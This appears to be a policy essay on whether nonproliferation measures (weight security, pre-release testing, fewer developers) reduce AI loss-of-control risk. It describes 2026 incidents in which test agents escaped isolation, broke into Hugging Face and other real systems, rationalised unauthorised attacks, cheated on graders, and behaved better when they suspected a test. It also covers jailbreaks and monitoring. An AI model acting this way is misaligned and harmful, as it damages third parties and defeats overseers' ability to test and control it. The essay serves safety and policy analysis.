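A narrow ban on releasing the weights of models with expert virology skills holds up fairly well against these objections. Few people need such a model on their own computer, defences such as vaccines take a long time to reach everyone, and a mistaken release could not be undone. The case for restricting models that are good at hacking is weaker, because defenders can use the same skill to find the vulnerabilities they need to fix. In both cases, somebody has to measure the skill before the weights are released, and China has to take part, because an American ban alone would not cover the best open-weight models.

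### What a barrier against thieves does to a model

Securing model weights directly reduces the risk of one route to loss of control, in which someone deliberately releases an agent without safeguards, because that person usually needs the weights.

Securing weights can also hinder a misaligned model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats theft of weights, the company's own models hacking their way out, and attackers using hijacked models to break in as security risks to be handled together. The company had begun a company-wide effort in April, which included moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both changes would hinder a spy as well as a model trying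 to copy itself to a rented server.

But a model can do harm while its weights stay in the developer's data centre, because an AI agent acts by sending commands, which can reach computers anywhere in the world. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the data centre limits outgoing data to ten gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take 100 days, long enough for someone to notice. A command that breaks into another company's server might be smaller than a kilobyte, so the limit would not slow it.

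| Measure | Thief stealing the weights | Model copying its weights out | Model attacking others from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks on staff | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| Fewer accounts that can reach the weights | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Limit on the amount of data leaving | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Outgoing connections blocked by default | Helps | Helps | Helps where test machines are included |
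| Watching what the model writes and does | Little effect | Helps | Helps |

The incidents of 2026 belong in the last column.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than customers get, to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work in an isolated machine without internet access. OpenAI found that agents got around the isolation, left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of the damage.

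The agents tried to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that group accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents seldom gave up, and they searched other companies' systems for answers. Most already had the correct answer by then, but they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found it, so they continued for days without improving their scores.

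Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, and some of them recognised the problem. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another held back until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead, which it took as permission. A few refused to take part, and some interfered with the others to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

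In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the messages meant. Staff repaired the damage and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A security alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own models the next day and went public on 21 July.

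OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also tightened isolation and access to weights, and began requiring automated monitoring of a sufficiently capable model's written reasoning whenever it uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

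OpenAI had such monitors before July but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is an easy test for the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using lessons from this incident. Still, the estimate suggests that OpenAI had not taken a fairly ordinary precaution.

### Anthropic's three incidents

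OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that supplied the test environment. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

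Three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated cases.

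Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspect records. It later paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The tests resumed with software that blocks escape attempts before they run, and outside testers had to agree to similar precautions. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also named two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way to convenient beliefs, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

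The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that intentionally included internet access. Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed break-ins by its models during testing.

### The September pause

Another failure soon followed OpenAI's new precautions. On 20 September, an agent doing search tasks with a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had prepared a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough) for the run. The company admitted that it "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

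Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes this time, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If this alert counted as one of the most severe, the model kept running for five times as long as the August rule gave staff to rule out a false alarm.

OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

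OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and the results listed in *Securing our frontier model training environment* included escapes from hardened machines and new paths to the internet. Finding these in a deliberate search is better than finding them during a training run, but they are also a reason not to treat the barriers as finished. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and models need one review before staff can use them and another before release.

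### Why a possession rule would not have prevented this

OpenAI and Anthropic lawfully held these models throughout. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three incidents, and OpenAI's account describes stolen credentials, code and data but does not mention the research model's weights leaving the company. An inspector checking that only authorised developers held frontier models would have found no violation at either company, even while their agents were inside other people's servers.

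Better protection of the weights would not have been enough to prevent the incidents either. Anthropic did most of its security work before it discovered them, and says its internal security played no part in them. The open connection was in another company's test environment, which people guarding weights had no particular reason to inspect.

OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters. A regime that bases its security standard on what a terrorist group could do may set it too low to stop a frontier model, which already runs inside the developer's systems. To protect against the models themselves, the standard would have to rise as they became more capable, regardless of what terrorists could do.

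Before these events, Bengio and colleagues named capability, propensity and opportunity as the conditions for a severe loss of control. All three were present to some degree at authorised developers. But people were able to stop the models, which were trying to pass a test rather than to escape human control for good. OpenAI's description of the episode as a "warning shot" seems about right.

Closed weights did help afterwards. OpenAI could quarantine its research model because it knew where the weights were. If it had published them in June, it could not have quarantined the model, and anyone could have run it without the new monitoring. Limiting who holds the weights preserves the ability to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it does not ensure that the holder will stop the model in time.

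### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Protecting weights means fewer people can see what a developer is doing. A company or government could use security rules to hide reckless work, and other states would learn of it too late to object. Outside experts would also lose the chance to spot mistakes the developer had missed.

Openness helped uncover failures over the summer. Anthropic started looking for incidents of its own only because OpenAI had published its failure. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. A secret government project with the same problem would have had strong reasons to keep quiet, and other developers might have gone on running faulty tests for months. Secrecy within an organisation can do similar harm. OpenAI doesn't blame secrecy for the warning that got lost between May and July, but restricting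 what staff can share with each other would make such losses more likely.

Barnett and Scher rate a single American government AI project low on misuse risk, partly because it would limit the spread of the technology, but high on the risk of loss of control. These ratings are their own judgements, but they illustrate how a nonproliferation regime could reduce misuse without reducing the risks from AI systems themselves.

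Confidential inspection could ease the conflict. Inspectors would examine sensitive material on the developer's premises and publish their conclusions without revealing it. OpenAI has begun to try this at company level. It let METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate the July incident and publish their own report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a wider pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, whose assessors work on site in a secure environment. The pilot has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

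The examinations of OpenAI by METR and other outside organisations are encouraging evidence that experts can inspect a frontier developer without taking its weights. But OpenAI chose to invite them, and a reckless company could decline to invite anyone. Every inspector is also another person who might leak something. Rival governments would trust one another's inspectors much less than OpenAI trusts METR, so an agreement between them would need a right of access that doesn't depend on the host's goodwill.

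### Results for the test cases

Securing model weights helps most against an *outsider attack*. Chip controls are easy to get round if attackers can steal a trained model instead of training their own, and weight security closes that route. A red line on publication would keep them from getting the weights through open release. This protection lasts only until someone else publishes a model that is good enough, so agreement with China matters more here than further security at American data centres.

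Restricting open release also works against an *outsider release*, for the same reason, provided the red line covers hacking and the ability to operate independently. A rule that covered only virology would leave the most useful tools for such a release on public websites.

Securing weights and keeping them closed partly reduce the risk from a *developer accident*. Security barriers make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, and closed weights let the developer withdraw it. Neither stops a model from attacking outsiders from where it already runs, which is what happened in the 2026 accident. The measures aimed at that kind of accident were monitoring, isolated test machines and a working shutdown mechanism. A signatory could neglect all three while guarding its weights very well.

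Weight security does almost nothing to slow a race between signatories, and may do some harm. A government that cannot see into a rival's laboratory has to guess how far ahead the rival is, and a frightened government will probably guess high. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to leave laboratories open to spying by superpowers, which avoids some of this guessing. But it also lets a rival steal the leader's work and catch up, which could make the leader hurry.

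## Testing models and screening users before release

A developer that keeps its weights closed can choose who uses the model and for what. Developers test a new model for dangerous skills, compare the results with a threshold, and then decide which requests to refuse and which customers to turn away. In 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions. Both the companies and the government were trying to prevent misuse, but they can also use these checks to look for misalignment.

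### From a dangerous skill to a refused request

Researchers can test a model's skill in biology by giving people a hard scientific task and seeing how much the model helps. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from such a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of its ideas.

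Hacking is easier to measure because an attack either works or fails. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The developer then compares the results with its thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These thresholds are descriptions rather than scores, so someone has to decide whether the results meet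 them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents, agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asked what higher score would have met it.

Anthropic used most of the available responses within a few months. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which could both find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 9 June it released a successor in two versions, which are the same model with different filters. *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out* (Schenck, 2026) describes them as Mythos 5, for security researchers, and Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, for everyone else.

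Fable's filters block requests for break-in tests, attack code and most biological research. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through a product that limits it to scanning their code for flaws.

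Filters also block legitimate work. In early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. Attackers look for "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that experts could bypass the safeguards on every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A few hours of expert work would not deter a state, though it might stop a small gang.

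### The American measures of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, with a leading role for the director of the National Security Agency, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A model that scores above the test's threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and the government invites its developer to share it before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to allow up to 30 days for this.

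The order's scheme is voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced a model off the market by other means.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company received an export control directive to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer. The directive did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.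 Anthropic examined a demonstration and found that it revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but its general objection is reasonable. Nobody knows how to prevent all jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release one. Anthropic did not object to government vetoes in principle, and said it wanted a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

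Much less is public about the voluntary framework that followed from the executive order. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (September 2026), from the Center for American Progress, calls it a secret licensing system in practice. The Center, a think tank that has demanded the framework's publication, says that the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, and that people have sued to make the government publish the text. While the text stays secret, outsiders cannot check how strict the framework is or whether it covers anything beyond hacking.

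### What misuse testing provides for other dangers

A government that wants to test for misalignment needs people who understand frontier models, and testing for misuse gives people that understanding. In the United States, many of these people work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models from five leading companies under agreements with them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that CAISI has the expertise but cannot stop a release, while the security agencies have authority but less experience with models.

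Governments also need secure places to test models. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society. Testers could use the same rooms and clearances to study how a model behaves when it has a chance to act against its instructions.

Incident reports have already proved useful for this. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also found a fourth break-in, from January, while collecting records to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A duty to report every serious incident, whether a person or an AI system caused it, would serve both purposes.

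The power to delay a release can also reduce the risks from AI systems themselves only if the law defines it broadly enough. The June directive worked within hours, but it relied on export law, which applies only when foreigners have access. A misaligned model used only by Americans in the United States would be just as dangerous, and a ban on foreign access would not stop it.

Misuse testing can also cause accidents. The summer's break-ins happened during hacking tests, in which testers often switch off a model's safeguards. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. A regime that requires more hacking tests therefore also needs rules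 for containing models during those tests.

### Testing what a model can do and what it would do

Misuse tests measure whether a model has the skill to provide something dangerous when testers ask for it. To test for misalignment, testers instead give the model an ordinary job with an opportunity to cheat, deceive or escape, and observe how it behaves when nobody has asked for harm.

Successes and failures in these tests do not carry the same weight.

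| Test | The model does the dangerous thing | The model does not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | It has the skill, whatever it believed about the situation | It may lack the skill, or the testers may have failed to bring it out, or it may have held back |
| Behaviour | It may do the same elsewhere | It may be safe, or it may have recognised the test |

If a model writes working attack code in a test, the testers know it has that ability. Good behaviour is much harder to interpret, and it is the result a developer hopes for before a release. Skill tests can also mislead, since a model could hide what it can do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists hidden capabilities among the limits of its analysis, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

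A little arithmetic shows how much this recognition could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *a* when it suspects a test and at a rate *b* when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in a share *s* of cases. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

$$r = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten laboratory runs but only one out of ten real jobs, testers would measure a rate of 9.7%, while the rate in real work would be 31.3%. They would underestimate the problem by a factor of about three even if they counted correctly.

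The two shares are invented, but the 7% and 34% come from an experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

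The experiment took a couple of days and covers one artificial task, and its author calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test even without the extra line, in which case 34% is not its rate when it suspects nothing. But a second observation makes the result more worrying. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading. If it had simply become more honest, it should have improved on both.

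### The late-2026 figures on test awareness

Anthropic checks a model's internal states, as well as what it writes, for signs that it believes it is being tested. An investigator uses tools that read some of those states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect that belief to something the model chose to do. In Anthropic's automated audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from the company's system card.

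The figures show that awareness of tests is common, and higher in the newest model. The score doesn't record whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, so it doesn't establish that 43% of the model's good behaviour was an act. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The figures also come from audits, which may look more like tests than a customer's work does, so they are weak evidence of how often the model is suspicious in normal use.

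Models can behave worse when they suspect they are in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's July incident, in which the model tried to plant malicious code through a real developer. In the simulated versions, Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated, and then attacked. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

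Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believed it was in a simulation, because a model that attacks under that belief will attack real people when the belief is wrong. A developer who dismissed an attack in a test because the model knew nothing was real would overlook this risk.

Good behaviour is harder to explain. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. If two well-equipped teams can't settle this for models they have studied closely, a treaty inspector with 30 days would struggle too.

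Monitoring models after testing, the usual fallback, is also getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Models that nobody releases

Better tests would still come too late if a regime required them only before release, because the developer's own staff may have used the model for months by then.

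On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report is based on more than two dozen sources. Faisal (2026), summarising the report, wrote that staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training stronger ones.

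Under a misuse regime, the first option would count as a success, since no terrorist can use a model that never leaves the company. Anthropic replied to Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its August risk report supports this, at least for the kinds of misalignment that the company knows about or that appear only in certain situations. Anthropic considers these less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through internal use. An agent working for a developer may be able to change the code that trains the next model or the software that monitors it, which a customer's agent usually can't do.

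Models that companies use internally also speed up AI research. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. A company that holds back its best model gives up some sales, but it can still use the model to build a better one.

Pre-release rules may even encourage companies to keep models for internal use. If a government can withdraw a product three days after launch for reasons it won't explain, a company has more reason not to release its next model. The June directive did apply inside Anthropic, but only to foreign staff, who had to stop using Mythos 5. Their American colleagues could have continued.

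The obvious remedy is to require the review before staff start using a model. Anthropic and OpenAI already conduct a review at that stage. But a regulator learns of a release because the company announces it, while outsiders may not know when employees first get access. A rule for internal use would therefore have to require companies to notify the regulator, protect employees who report violations, and give inspectors a right of entry.

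### Adding loss of control to the list

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a shared review before release that would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral technical body would set the standards, and authorised auditors would test models and certify those that passed. The rules would apply to open models too. The United States could enforce them by requiring cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check a foreign model's certificate before hosting it.

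Some of the necessary review processes and laws already exist. MacCarthy notes that China already reviews AI systems before release to control their content and could adapt that process to safety. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress.

Asia Society is more doubtful, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has an institution that combines technical skill with the authority to act on test results, and the American process concentrates on hacking. Asia Society expects cooperation to begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and to reach loss of control only in "the most optimistic scenario". The two governments would also have to agree on what "loss of control" means, and Chinese officials and experts use the term in several ways. Companies might object that a certificate amounts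 to a licence, which is already a complaint about the voluntary American scheme.

Test awareness is a more basic problem. An auditor can certify that a model couldn't complete a set of attacks under specified conditions. To certify that the model would never attempt one, the auditor must be confident that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that models don't. A certificate for "human control" could therefore give buyers and governments more confidence than the tests justify.

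The proposal is still worth adopting in a narrower form. Auditors can measure the skills that a severe loss of control would require, such as breaking out of a closed environment, copying files to another server or evading a monitor. Hacking tests already cover some of these skills. If a model lacked them, auditors would have fairly firm evidence for passing it. If it had them, it would need strong containment however it behaved in the audit, and the developer would have to show that the containment worked. Approval would then not rely entirely on a judgement about the model's intentions. To do much good, however, these requirements would have to apply before the developer used the model internally.

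### Where each test case comes out

Testing and screening work best against an *outsider attack*. They force a terrorist group to defeat the filters, pass an identity check or find another model. Finding another model is the easiest of the three, and the American framework leaves that option open if it does exempt Chinese open-weight models.

They also help with an *outsider release* when the agent runs on a developer's servers. Every step the agent takes then goes through those servers, so the developer can stop it by closing the account. The developer can't stop an agent built on downloaded weights this way, because it has no account to close.

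The staff, secure rooms and incident reports used in misuse testing are also useful for a *developer accident*, and tests of a model's ability to escape can indicate how much containment it needs. But passing a behaviour test is weak evidence that a model is safe, and a review before release does not protect anyone during the earlier months of internal use. Testing a model with its safeguards off also adds some risk.

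A *signatory race* would continue largely as before, because a company can hold back a product and still use it for research. Tests would help a little if every competitor had to take them, because none could gain an advantage by skipping them. The American measures of 2026 do not cover every competitor, and an American developer could reasonably complain that it has to wait while its Chinese rivals publish.

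## Whether fewer developers would mean safer development

Chip controls, weight security and user screening do little directly to prevent a developer accident or a race between signatories, but all three make it harder to become a frontier developer, which could reduce both risks indirectly. With two such developers instead of twenty, there are fewer places where an accident can start, and fewer rivals might mean less pressure to hurry. This is the strongest reason to expect a regime aimed at misuse to reduce these other dangers too, though whether it does depends on how the remaining developers behave.

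### Counting the places where an accident can start

Suppose there are *n* developers, and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Developers | Risk at each | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
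|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |

Excluding eighteen of the twenty developers removes almost nine-tenths of the risk if the remaining two stay as careful as before. If those two race and the risk from each reaches 20%, the total risk is slightly higher than it was with twenty developers. The break-even point is about 18%, so each could become nine times as dangerous before exclusion increased the total risk.

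That margin is large only because the cut in developers is so large. The US government's testing centre has agreements with five leading companies, which is closer to the real number of frontier developers in America. If each developer carries a 5% risk, going from five to two would lower the total risk from 23% to 10%. That gain would disappear if the risk from each of the remaining two rose to 12%, which is 2.4 times the original level.

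A misuse regime might not achieve even a reduction from five developers to two. Terrorist groups are not training frontier models, so keeping chips from them would not reduce the number of developers. A rogue state's project might be careless, but it would probably also be less capable, and a severe loss of control requires a capable system. To get down to two developers, a regime would have to exclude companies that nobody suspects of planning an attack.

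The formula also assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's no more likely. But developers who train similar models in similar ways may share the same flaw. At the extreme, if all twenty developers would fail for the same reason, their joint risk is 2%, the same as for one developer, and excluding eighteen of them does not reduce it. In a middle case, there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that causes a catastrophe everywhere, and each developer has a further 1% risk of its own. The total risk is then 19% for twenty developers and 3% for two, so exclusion reduces it by 16 percentage points, compared with 29 if failures were independent.

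The break-ins of summer 2026, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all attacked real systems during testing, suggest that the middle case is realistic. Shared methods may also encourage firms to rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can launch a product early or test it for longer. An early launch wins customers from a rival only if both products turn out to be safe, which is more likely when the products are alike. In the model, firms with more similar methods are therefore more likely to launch too soon.

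### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Developers choose how careful to be, so *p* is not fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of that choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

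Only the winning team's AI matters. It works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Talent and resources mostly decide the race when *µ* is large, but a weak team can win by cutting corners when *µ* is small.

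In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it does win, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the two are equal:

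$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or the hostility halves the safety level. With more rivals, a team wins less often and so suffers less often from its own recklessness, while the temptation to be reckless stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

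| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Throughout this table, the risk is lower with fewer teams, which supports the indirect argument. But greater hostility can offset most of that reduction. If all teams know each other's capabilities, replacing five half-hostile teams with two fully hostile ones lowers the risk only from 45% to 42%. A regime that excludes some countries and leaves two rival great powers could easily have that effect.

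In this model, knowing more about capabilities mostly makes teams less safe, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions. But when teams are not completely hostile to one another and *µ* is small, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

The effect of adding teams also reverses when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large. More teams then lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At a hostility of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once *µ* passes about 3.8. By then the risk with two teams has already fallen to about 5%, so the extra teams reduce a risk that is already small.

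The model leaves out accidents before the finish, such as the break-ins of 2026.

### Why the last rival matters most

Later models differ on whether a race between two competitors is safer than a race among many. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which a catastrophe happens as soon as anyone crosses a threshold whose position nobody knows. The most reckless competitor therefore sets the risk for everyone. A more cautious competitor gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the competitors end up equally reckless.

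In the model, a single developer would take less risk than competitors would. If competitors fear the catastrophe more than they value winning, two is the most dangerous number of them. Recklessness then declines as more join, because a little extra risk rarely decides who wins in a crowded field. Under those conditions, a regime that reduced the number of developers from twenty to two would leave the world with the most dangerous number. If competitors instead value winning more than they fear the catastrophe, adding a third makes development more dangerous than it is with two.

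A year later, Polborn reached a different result with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, safety uses resources that could have gone into speed. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect the technology to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms do this because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

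In the same model, giving each firm more resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because they can then pursue both speed and safety. Rationing chips among the remaining firms might therefore make development less safe, even if denying chips to outsiders made it safer.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race among labs in one country. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Waiting a month gives safety research time to catch up, and a lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added together) by at least

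$$Nr + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much a lab dislikes waiting), *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the labs have at stake. The *Nr* term grows with the number of labs because each lab considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The other term comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

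| Arrangement | Hazard reduction needed to accept one month's delay | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |
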